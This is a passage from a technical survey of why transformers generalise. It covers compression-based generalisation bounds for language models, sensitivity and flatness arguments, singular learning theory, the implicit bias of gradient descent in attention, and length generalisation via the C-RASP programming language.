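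Random guessing is also a low standard for a language model, so Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from how often it followed the preceding few tokens. The best chain uses one preceding token and has a bound of 10.5 bits. GPT-2 small has a bound of 7.6 bits, so it has clearly learned more than token-pair statistics. But a GPT-2 restricted to four tokens of context has a bound of 7.9 bits, so extending the context to as many as 1,024 tokens improves the guarantee by only 0.3 bits.

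### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Larger models usually train on more text. The customary ratio is about 20 tokens per weight, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, ask what happens to the token-level bound along this path. For *N* weights stored in *b* bits each and *D* training tokens, they define a complexity

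$$\mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2$$

and prove that the loss of the rounded and smoothed model on redrawn tokens exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\text{loss added by rounding})$$

The improvement comes from the variance term Σ. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a loss that jumps between the two ends of its range, which makes long runs of luck fairly likely. Such runs are much rarer if the loss usually stays close to a value that could be computed beforehand. Σ measures how far the loss strays from such a value on the training data, by comparing the loss on each token with the average loss under the model's own predicted probabilities. When Σ is small, the large factor ln *V* multiplies 𝒞 instead of √𝒞, which is much larger because 𝒞 is well below 1. Smoothing adds the term √(2𝒞).

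Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 1/20 of a weight per token. The complexity is 3 ln 2/20, a little over 0.10, which they round up to 1/9. In nats, the units of the natural logarithm (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the terms are:

- 11/9 ≈ 1.22 for the complexity times ln *V*;
- 0.03 for the variance term, taking Σ as 0.1;
- 0.47 for smoothing;
- 0.1 for rounding.

The total is about 1.8 nats. The training loss of such a model is near 2, so its loss on redrawn tokens is at most about 3.8, while random guessing gives nearly 11. The older square-root form would give about 2.6 nats instead of the 1.25 from the complexity and variance terms, even assuming a loss range of only 11.

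A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to giving the next token a probability of about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 7 at a loss of 2. The guarantee also applies to a smoothed model, which differs from the one people would use. The best smoothing parameter is about 𝒞/(1+𝒞), which is 0.1 here, so text generated from the smoothed model would have a uniformly random vocabulary entry at about one position in ten.

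Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They chose checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per weight and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not round properly. Across the remaining sizes, from 70 million weights upwards, the bound improved along with the training loss. Σ and the loss added by rounding also fell, but both account for only small terms in the bound. In their fit, Σ levels off at about 0.27, which would add only 0.06 nats to the worked example. The two large terms, 1.22 and 0.47 in the example, do not shrink if the number of bits per weight is fixed.

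Showing that the gap keeps shrinking therefore requires a description of the model whose length grows more slowly than the number of weights. Finzi and colleagues estimate this length from the training run. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, both train on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved model. At the end the receiver has the text and the trained model, and the total length of the message is the total loss over training. Encoding the same text with the finished model would take a shorter message. The difference in length, the area between the training curve and its final level, estimates how much information the model has absorbed.

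In the usual scaling law, one part of the loss falls with the amount of training text $D$ like $D^{-\beta}$, with β about 0.37. The area then grows like $D^{1-\beta}$, so training on ten times as much text increases the information in the model only 4.3 times, and the information per token drops to 43% of its previous value. For the Pythia models, this estimate is longer than the plain 4-bit description, and the fitted curves predict that it becomes shorter above roughly 20 billion weights.

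The estimate has a logical gap, because the difference between two message lengths is not a message from which anyone could rebuild the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, call it non-rigorous and replace it with a working code. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using a random seed shared with the receiver. A teacher model trained on real data selects one batch, by a rule that makes the selected text follow the teacher's distribution. The message records only which batch the teacher selected. The sender and receiver each train a copy of the student on that batch, so the receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. Each step adds roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student to the message length, which is very little when their predictions nearly match.

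For models trained at the customary ratio, the whole message takes about 1 bit per weight. Using 1 bit instead of 3 in the worked example would reduce its two large terms from 1.7 nats to 0.7. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for billion-weight language models trained at this ratio. These bounds are tighter than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding added no loss, and they improve with scale. The bounds apply to the student, whose loss stays slightly above the teacher's. Running the encoder can be too slow to be practical, so Qiu and colleagues compute the message length by sampling from the teacher directly.

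### A fine-tuning update of under a kilobyte

A model's description can be far shorter if it only has to cover what fine-tuning changed. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study a training method in which a model writes answers, a program checks them, and the rewarded answers become more likely. They fix the base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, in advance, so the description has to cover only the update to its weights.

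Sampling complicates the argument because the model's score on a problem varies between attempts, with probabilities that depend on the update. The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the update. At each step, it adds a separate random draw from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each vocabulary entry's logit divided by the sampling temperature, then outputs the entry with the highest total. This produces each token with exactly its softmax probability. Given the noise, the answer is a fixed function of the problem and the update, and the noise has the same distribution for every update. The standard argument therefore applies to pairs of problem and noise.

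For *n* training problems, *k* sampled answers to each and an update of *C* bits, the guaranteed accuracy is the accuracy on the training problems minus

$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Zhu and colleagues sample 64 answers to each problem they score, so the factor in front of the square root is 1.125. To keep the penalty to 8 points at 95% confidence, the square root must be at most 0.0711. With 456,285 problems in the mathematics data, the numerator can then be at most 4,615. Subtracting the two logarithmic terms and dividing by ln 2 leaves about 6,600 bits, or 830 bytes. A single 64 × 64 matrix of 16-bit numbers would take about ten times as much.

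Zhu and colleagues get the update this small with a method called TinyLoRA. At each of 249 places in the network, 16 trainable numbers determine how much of each of 16 fixed random matrices goes into the update. They round the resulting 3,984 numbers to five levels and compress them. Training such a small update directly by reinforcement learning works poorly, so they first train a teacher with a much larger update. They then train the model with the small update, the student, to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on text the student writes. This step, called on-policy distillation, raises the bounds by 15 points on average. The theorem still applies because the penalty depends only on the final update, not on how it was found. The student keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

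The table applies the formula to the reported update sizes. The last column adds 2.2 points because accuracy was measured on a random sample of 4,096 training problems rather than all of them.

| Task | Training problems | Update (bits) | Penalty for the update (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
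| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

These totals agree with the reported gap of 6 to 11 points between the bounds and the students' measured accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also use a stricter standard than the pretraining papers, counting a bound as non-vacuous only if it beats both random guessing and the base model. Their bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points.

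The weak point is that the description leaves out the base model, which is legitimate only if the base model is independent of the training problems. The mathematics problems come from NuminaMath, a collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its pretraining could have included them. If it did, the 95% confidence is not justified.

### Prompts and stand-in models

A prompt is an even shorter description. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, leave the model unchanged, search for a good prompt, and use a language model's probability for the prompt's text as *P*(*h*). The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a description length of 17.4 nats, or 25 bits, when it follows a sentence saying that a prompt for hate-speech detection comes next. With at most a few hundred labelled comments, the bound on its error is 46.8% at 90% confidence,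 and its measured test error is 11.2%. A longer prompt that they optimised for accuracy alone has a description length of 83.3 nats and an error bound of 163%.

Madras and colleagues count any bound below 100% error as non-vacuous. A coin toss would give 50% error, and only one of the six combinations of prompt and introduction they report has a bound below that, at 46.8%. They describe this as a promising step but acknowledge that the bound is too high to be useful in itself.

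Another approach leaves the trained model alone and describes a simpler stand-in that behaves similarly. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) does this. Whenever the trained model is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree, so the trained model's error is at most the stand-in's error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* uses a similar substitution, with a stand-in built from a sparse autoencoder's features.

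Bazinet and colleagues tested two transformers that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using stand-ins whose trained part takes about 2 kilobytes. Under a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, the smaller transformer, DistilBERT, has a bound of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012. GPT-2 has a bound of 0.152 and a test loss of 0.010. The maximum of 0.18 suggests that the loss depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong label. If so, a model that always gave both labels equal probability would score 0.08. GPT-2's bound is higher than that, so it would be non-vacuous only because it is below the maximum. Under the 0-1 loss, both transformers' bounds are below the 50% error rate of random guessing.

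### Why not just hold out a test set?

A held-out sample gives a tighter guarantee than compression and takes less work. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for fresh problems that does not depend on description length. They intend it for problems from a new distribution, but it applies equally to the original one. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 points, compared with 10.9 in the compression bound for the mathematics model. Setting those problems aside would use less than 1% of the data. The held-out guarantee would also work for the teacher, which is more accurate than the student.

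The difference is larger for pretraining. Normally trained GPT-2 small has a validation loss of 4.35 bits. If it had the same loss on 10,000 held-out documents, Hoeffding's inequality with α = 0.01 would give a bound of about 4.6 bits on new documents, including their contexts. The compression bound is 12.12 bits, for a much worse model. Even in the experiments of Bazinet and colleagues, which also cover image classifiers, the tightest bounds came from stand-in models trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest.

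One practical advantage of stand-ins is that the target model can train on all the labelled data, because the disagreement can be measured on unlabelled examples. Otherwise, the reason to use compression bounds is that they can help explain why a model generalises, which Nagarajan found that held-out tests don't do. The clearest example is the mathematics update, whose 7,726 bits amount to 0.017 bits per training problem. That is too few to store the answers, so the improvement must come from something that many problems share. Even this explanation is incomplete, because a tiny update might also make the base model produce answers it had already memorised.

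Some experiments support the link between compression and generalisation more directly. In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on both random number sequences and sequences that followed simple rules. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models' recall of the random sequences failed much sooner than their recall of the regular ones. Qiu and colleagues' measure of description length also correctly predicts that models gradually overfit when trained repeatedly on the same data.

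A bound explains more the closer it comes to the real model's performance. Normally trained GPT-2 beats random guessing by 11.3 bits per token on validation text, and the document-level bound accounts for 3.5 of them. In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, the guarantee covers about 80% of the improvement, but only for redrawn tokens in training contexts. A long description is poor evidence against a model, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found. Normally trained GPT-2, for example, has a bound of 70.76 bits despite its good results on validation text. A short description, in turn, does not explain why training produces a model that contains so little information. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the training curve, which is evidence of low information content, does not explain this either.

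## Why would training settle on a solution that generalises?

Many settings of a transformer's weights fit the same training data, including some that only memorise it. A full account of generalisation must therefore explain why training finds settings that also work on new data. Theorists have tried to explain this using the shape of the loss around different solutions, Bayesian statistics and the path that gradient descent takes.

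### Low degree and low sensitivity

Perhaps training favours simple functions. For functions of bits, the Fourier expansion gives "simple" a definition that does not depend on the network. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Every function of *n* bits is then a unique sum

$$f(x)=\sum_{P}c_P\prod_{i\in P}x_i$$

over sets *P* of positions, where the product for the empty set is 1. The degree of *f* is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, and its sparsity is the number of non-zero coefficients. If +1 stands for true, the AND of two bits is

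$$-\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_1x_2$$

which has degree 2 and sparsity 4. The parity of *n* bits, which records whether the number of −1s is even or odd, is the product of all the bits. It has sparsity 1 but the highest possible degree, *n*.

A low-degree bias would decide between functions that agree on the training data. Suppose the first bit is +1 in every training example. Then $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ fit equally well, and a learner with this bias returns $x_2$. Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers generalise this way. They proved it for two simpler kinds of network, but their evidence for transformers came from only three functions, as Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

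Hahn and Rofin give a reason for the bias that applies to the full architecture. They use average sensitivity, which for a function with outputs ±1 is the number of bits whose flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs. It equals $\sum_P c_P^2|P|$, so functions with most of their weight on large sets are sensitive. The average sensitivity is 1 for the two-bit AND. On *n* bits, it is *n* for parity and about √*n* for a majority vote.

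Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit of a long input of length *n* typically changes the average by only about 1/*n*. The network has to magnify this change to reverse its answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides each vector by the spread of its entries, which greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is tiny. But a slight change to the weights usually alters the spread and removes most of the magnification. Functions that depend on only a few bits avoid the problem because attention can concentrate on those bits. This fits the finding of Edelman and colleagues that transformers learn the parity of three hidden bits.

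The theorem quantifies this fragility for transformers with outputs ±1 whose width is more than 12 times their depth. Shifting the weights in a random direction, by however small an amount, changes the output on long enough inputs. The average squared change is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length *n*, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity the ratio is 1, which is the squared change that would result from replacing every output with an uninformative 0. For a majority vote the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem implies no such fragility.

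In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. For majority and two less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, labelled by a random function. The networks' answers over all 1,024 inputs were less sensitive than the random function, and new networks trained on those answers had flatter minima than networks trained on the true labels. This is evidence of a bias towards less sensitive functions, but it doesn't show that the bias improves generalisation, because nobody can predict the unseen labels of a random function.

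A bias towards low sensitivity might not help the addition checker generalise. Almost every random string of digits is a wrong sum and stays wrong when one digit changes, so a correct checker has very low average sensitivity. A checker that answers "right" only for the correct lines it has memorised has even lower sensitivity. The bias therefore makes training less likely to settle on a checker that answers randomly on unseen lines, but not on one that rejects them all.

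The theorem also covers only very long inputs, a single output and transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas language models attend only to earlier positions. It describes the loss around a solution, so it is relevant to training only to the extent that training tends towards flat minima.

### From a flat solution to a bound

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, turn the link between simplicity and flatness into a generalisation bound. They consider functions of *T* bits, now written as 0 and 1, that are weighted sums of ω parity terms. Each term covers *D* positions and equals 1 if they contain an even number of ones, and 0 otherwise. They require positive coefficients and ω ≤ *T*, and write out by hand the weights of a small transformer that computes such a function:

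- One position handles each term. It gives an attention score of 2 ln *T* to the term's *D* positions and 0 to the others. With *T* = 20 and *D* = 2, each of the two relevant positions receives 48.8% of the attention, and the remaining 19 positions (one is reserved for the output) share 2.3%.
- The attention output is then close to the fraction of ones among the relevant positions, which can be 0, 1/*D*, 2/*D* and so on up to 1.
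- The feedforward part looks up the answer for that fraction, using four units for each of the *D* + 1 possible values.
- A second attention layer adds up the ω answers, with attention weights proportional to the coefficients. Softmax weights are never negative, so negative coefficients would need extra heads.

The measure of sharpness here is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the trace. For the hand-built transformer, the trace is at most of order ω*D*³. The lookup must switch between 0 and 1 over gaps of width 1/*D*, so its slopes are proportional to *D*. Summing the squared slopes over about *D* units gives order *D*³ for each of the ω terms. With ω = 10, going from degree 2 to degree 4 raises the explicit upper bound on the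 trace 6.6-fold.

The next step is a PAC-Bayes bound, which charges a model for departing from a preference fixed in advance. Here the preference is Gaussian noise around zero weights, and the learner returns its trained weights plus noise of the same size. With *m* examples, the expected squared error of the noisy network is at most

$$\sigma^2\Big(G+\tfrac12R\Big)+2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2m}\Big(\frac{S}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)}$$

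with probability at least 1−δ. *G* is half the limit on the trace, *R* allows for the sharpness changing as the noise moves the weights, *S* limits the sum of the squared weights, and Σ limits how much the error varies between inputs. More noise increases the part due to sharpness and decreases the part due to weight size, so there is a best σ in between.

*G*, *R* and *S* come from the hand-built transformer, but the bound applies to a trained one. Lintilhac and Shaikh therefore assume that the trained network fits the training data exactly and is neither sharper nor larger than the hand-built one. Penalising size and sharpness during training would not guarantee this, because training could reduce one while increasing the other. But in their experiments with 20-bit inputs and degrees from 1 to 5, size and sharpness were both about a hundred times smaller in the trained networks than in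 the hand-built one. Trained networks can satisfy the assumption without working like the hand-built one, and few closely matched it.

For degree 2, sparsity 10 and length 20, they report that the bound is non-vacuous at 8,192 examples if they estimate *R* by experiment. If they instead prove a limit on *R*, the bound needs about 2 billion examples. There are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so 2 billion examples would include each one roughly 2,000 times.

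Even the figure of 8,192 is optimistic. It uses Σ = 0.01, the low end of the 0.01 to 0.1 range measured on trained networks, and Σ = 0.1 would make the bound more than four times as large. The usual proof also requires the limit Σ to hold for networks drawn from the preference fixed in advance, whose errors vary far more. The constants assume that the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, in which case always predicting the function's average gives a squared error of at most 0.25. In a worked calculation with a million examples, the partly measured bound is 0.33, which is higher than the 0.25 guaranteed by that constant guess.

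The evidence supports the trend the bound predicts better than it supports the bound's numerical values. Across 20 combinations of degree and sparsity, the measured generalisation gap grew faster than linearly with degree, and more steeply for functions with more terms, as the bound implies.

### Why writing out the steps helps with parity

A transformer that outputs the parity of *T* bits in one pass has to compute a function of degree *T*. If it writes down the running parity after each bit, each step combines the previous result with one new bit, a function of degree 2. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's formula, *G* is about 1.1 million for the parity of 20 bits and 1,556 for a two-bit step.

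The final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, so the bound on its error is *T* times the bound for one step. In the bound for a single pass, *T* appears in an exponent instead. The step-by-step result assumes that the training data include the correct running parities, so the learner gets more help as well as an easier function to learn.

Hahn and Rofin prove that any one-pass solution to parity must be fragile on long inputs, which also hinders parity on inputs longer than those in training. Comparing two upper bounds could not establish that one-pass parity is hard, because its bound might be loose. Hahn and Rofin also prove that when the model writes out its steps, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded as the input grows. In their experiments, sharpness with written steps was still low at around 300 bits.

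### Singular learning theory

A flat minimum has many nearby weight settings that do almost equally well. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how quickly their number falls as the standard gets stricter. Let *w*\* be a minimum of the population risk under the log loss, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose risk is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

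$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the good region when ε halves. If each of *d* weights matters separately and the minimum is bowl-shaped, λ is *d*/2. But if the loss depends on two weights only through their sum, as in $(u+v)^2$, the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½ instead of 1. Neural networks have many such redundancies, so λ can be far below *d*/2.

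A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution φ over weights and reweights it according to how well each setting fits *n* examples. The result is the posterior distribution. The free energy of a region *B* around *w*\* is minus the logarithm of its total weight, and Watanabe's formula gives its leading terms:

$$F_n=-\ln\int_B e^{-n\hat L(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;n\hat L(w^*)+\lambda\ln n$$

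Regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 2, the formula makes the simpler one about 10,000², or 100 million, times as probable with 10,000 examples. If the fits differ, which solution is more probable depends on the amount of data. A solution whose coefficient is lower by 10 but whose loss is higher by 0.001 nats would remain more probable until about 117,000 examples.

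The free energy also equals the total loss of a Bayesian who predicts the examples one after another. The formula therefore suggests that the expected loss on the next example exceeds the minimum by about λ/*n*, so a small coefficient λ means good generalisation. But the formula compares fixed minima of the population risk, so it doesn't cover a network that has memorised one training set, which is not such a minimum.

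The theory also connects to compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a code that gives shorter descriptions to functions occupying more of the weight space. For *n* independent examples from a distribution the model can represent exactly, the description of model and data together exceeds the ideal length by about λ ln *n*. The result leaves out a constant and holds only as *n* grows without limit, so, unlike the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, it gives no guarantee for a particular dataset.

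### Learning coefficients in language models

Nobody can compute *V*(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\text{average of }\hat L(w)-\hat L(w^*)\Big)$$

Their sampler takes gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards *w*\*. Its estimates were accurate on networks with up to 100 million weights and no nonlinear functions, for which theory gives the true coefficients. In an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

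The true coefficients of large transformers are unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues checked estimates indirectly by comparing them with compressibility in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with larger estimates tended to be harder to compress. For compression by rounding the weights, the relationship was linear over much of training.

Other researchers use the theory to study the structures that form inside a model. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses changes in the coefficient to divide the training of a two-layer language model into stages. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures how a model's components respond to small changes in the data distribution, and finds linked clusters of responses for material such as HTML markup and blocks of code. *Patterning* (2026) instead chooses training data to speed up or delay the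 formation of a circuit.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested such inferences against a mechanism they had identified separately. By intervening on Pythia-1B, they found 26 of its 144 attention heads and feedforward parts that help it close nested brackets. In the fully trained model, removing components with larger coefficients tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16.

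Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the estimates. Under standard settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, second derivatives accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next correction added about 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing as they gave the loss more weight in the sampling, when it should have settled at λ. At this scale, the measurements give little evidence of the higher-order flatness that distinguishes λ from ordinary sharpness.

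### Is gradient descent Bayesian?

Most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian learning. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that gradient descent need not find the weights with the highest posterior probability.

Training has some connection to sampling from a Bayesian posterior, because it computes each gradient on a small random batch, which adds noise. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), training would sample from a version of the posterior if this noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in weight space. Real gradient noise varies with both direction and position. For instance, where a network fits every training example almost perfectly, each example's gradient is close to zero and the noise nearly disappears.

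*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) argues for a weaker correspondence between training and Bayesian sampling. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, with some regions hard to reach. Under reasonable training settings, the model's long-run distribution is a tempered posterior (one that weights the data differently from the standard posterior), adjusted for how accessible each region is. This account is more plausible than exact Bayesian sampling, but it still describes the long run, and a language model's training usually stops when its data and computing budget runs out.

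### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Theorems about gradient descent avoid the Bayesian assumption, but so far they cover only very simple models. The basic case is a linear classifier trained with logistic loss on data that some linear rule separates perfectly. Many rules make no errors on such data, but gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example. Once the classifier gets every example right, the loss on each one falls roughly exponentially with its distance from the boundary. The closest examples therefore dominate the gradient, and further training mainly moves the boundary away from them.

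*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies this result directly to a transformer without softmax whose output is linear in its trained weights. Softmax makes the output nonlinear, but *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) shows that a similar margin problem describes which tokens attention selects.

A later theorem, in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025), covers a single attention layer in which one trained vector determines every token's score, in the limit of very small gradient steps. It assumes that each training sequence contains exactly one token that indicates the label and that all the other tokens are irrelevant. If the trained vector's direction converges, which the theorem does not prove, it converges to the direction that puts the informative tokens' scores ahead of the others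 by the widest margin.

As the vector grows, the gap between the scores widens and softmax attention approaches a hard choice. In a sequence of 20 tokens, the informative token gets 89% of the attention if its score is 5 higher than every other token's, and 99.9% if it is 10 higher. But growth can be very slow. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a max-margin result under squared loss for a minimal model that finds an earlier match in its input and copies the associated value. The attention weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so they are only about twice as large after a million steps as after a thousand. Theorems that assume hard attention, such as the parameter-counting bound of Yang, Srebro and Li, are therefore approximations even for this model.

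Training can also concentrate attention when the task does not require it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training the attention scores and the values together pushes attention onto few tokens, even if spreading it out would give the same predictions. The paper connects this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention without being informative. In such cases the bias affects which implementation of a function the model learns, but does not directly affect whether the function is correct on new data.

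Softmax can also weaken an effect that researchers have proved without it. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (2026) proves that training draws a very small softmax-free attention model towards a simpler family of functions among those it can represent. In experiments on two-token inputs, the same tendency appeared with softmax, but more slowly.

The most restrictive of these assumptions is that there is one informative token. No single character determines whether 555+446=1001 is correct, so the theorem on token selection does not cover even the addition checker.

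## When does a transformer trained on short inputs succeed on longer ones?

Suppose the addition checker is trained on sums of up to 50 digits and then tested on sums of 100 digits. The bounds in the earlier sections guarantee nothing about the longer sums, because a 100-digit sum has probability zero under the training distribution. A checker that judges every sum of up to 50 digits correctly and rejects all longer ones still has zero population risk.

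Length generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Trained transformers achieve it on some tasks but fail on others that look no harder. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trace many of these differences to whether a program that only counts and compares could do the task.

### Programs that count

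C-RASP is a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024 to describe what transformers can compute. A program computes several values at every position *i* of a string. It can test which letter stands at *i*, count the positions up to *i* where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true/false values with "and" and "not". Its answer is the last true/false value it computes at the final position. This program accepts strings with more a's than b's:

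$$A(i)=\#\{j\le i:\ x_j=\text{a}\}$$
$$B(i)=\#\{j\le i:\ x_j=\text{b}\}$$
$$M(i)=\big[\,B(i)+1\le A(i)\,\big]$$

On the string abbaa, *A* takes the values 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and *B* takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2, 2. *M* is true only at the first and last positions, so the program accepts.

A transformer can do the same. A head that gives every position the same score computes an average, so it can output the fraction of a's so far. The feedforward part then compares this with the fraction of b's. In a string of a million letters, a lead of one letter is a difference of one millionth, so the comparison has to switch from false to true over a tiny change in its input. Huang and colleagues allow their transformers a step function for this, which ordinary feedforward layers can only approximate.

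An extended version of C-RASP lets a program test whether the position *i* is a multiple of a fixed number, or look at the letter a fixed distance back. This version matches transformers that have a learned vector for each position, while the basic version matches those with no position information.

### Why parity has no program

Parity here means deciding whether the number of a's is even. We first consider a basic program running on strings made only of a's. A condition that tests only the letter has the same value at every position, so the count of positions that satisfy it either stays at zero or grows by one with each letter. Sums of such counts are linear functions of the length, and two of these cross at most once. Any comparison between them is therefore always true or always false beyond some length, and so is anything the program builds from it. The program can't compute parity,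 because the correct answer changes with every added letter.

With access to positions, the program can solve this special case by testing whether the last position is even. It still can't solve parity, where b's may stand between the a's. If each a is surrounded by the same long run of b's, with the spacing a multiple of every period in the program and longer than any distance it looks back, then every a has the same neighbourhood and the same position relative to each period. The extra tests therefore don't help the program determine how many a's came before, and the earlier argument applies again.

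Some other simple tasks have no program either, including the flip-flop task (finding the most recent letter other than a filler), copying strings with repeated symbols, and adding *n*-digit numbers. Huang and colleagues rule out the last two by proving that any task their theory covers can be completed from the second half of the input and a summary of the first half whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying and addition need longer summaries. The addition checker fails this test too, because judging a line of the form *x*+0=*x* means comparing two long numbers digit by digit, which no short summary of the first number allows.

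### What the idealised learner minimises

The theorem of Huang and colleagues is about a learner that nobody could build. For each *n*, it receives the correct output for every input of length up to *n*/2. It considers all transformers that can read *n* tokens and reproduce those outputs exactly, provided that their use of positions doesn't depend on where in the context the input starts. From these it picks one whose penalty is within 1/*n* of the lowest achievable. The penalty is the sum of

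- the number of layers and heads;
- the number of bits used for the weights and for rounding inside attention;
- the largest rank of any value matrix;
- the largest norms of the weight matrices and of the token, position and bias vectors;
- a term for attention that depends on position alone, $\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{j}\,|p_1^{\top}K^{\top}Q\,p_j|^2$.

Here $p_j$ is the vector for position *j*, and *K* and *Q* are a head's key and query matrices. The last term penalises heads that link distant positions merely because of the distance between them, since short training inputs would never test such links. There is no penalty on the network's width.

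If a task has a program in extended C-RASP, then beyond some length $N_0$ every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, twice the longest training input. The proof first translates the program into transformers whose penalty stays below a fixed bound at every length. Transformers within that bound can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rules it out once the training inputs are long enough to include that input.

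The theorem's assumptions are far from real training. The learner sees every string of a's and b's of length up to 50, about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ in all. It also finds a near-perfect minimum of the penalty, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. The theorem covers transformers with learned position vectors or none, but not those with the rotary encodings common in current models.

The prediction of failure has weaker support than the prediction of success. Huang and colleagues prove that the penalty must grow without limit for tasks outside a class that may equal C-RASP or be slightly more general. A transformer may still succeed on such a task at twice the training length, but failures keep recurring if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths.

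### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem gives no value for $N_0$. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) look for one in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. Their learner tries programs in order of increasing complexity and returns the first that fits every string up to length *N*. They ask how large *N* must be, given the complexity of the correct program, for the learner to generalise to longer strings.

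Programs with large constants require long training strings. For example, the shortest string on which the rules "#b ≤ #a" and "99 × #b ≤ 100 × #a" disagree, where # counts occurrences, has 99 a's and 100 b's, so strings of up to 198 letters cannot distinguish them. Chen and colleagues prove that training strings of length of order *T*² are enough for one-layer C-RASP programs with constants up to *T*. For a restricted kind of two-layer program with *K* heads, their bound is of order $T^{O(K)}$.

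They also prove that a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer on every string. Given a bound, one can decide equivalence by running both programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, given an algorithm that decides equivalence, one can list all the programs up to a certain size, find the pairs that differ, and search for the shortest string that separates each pair. The length of the longest of these strings is the bound.

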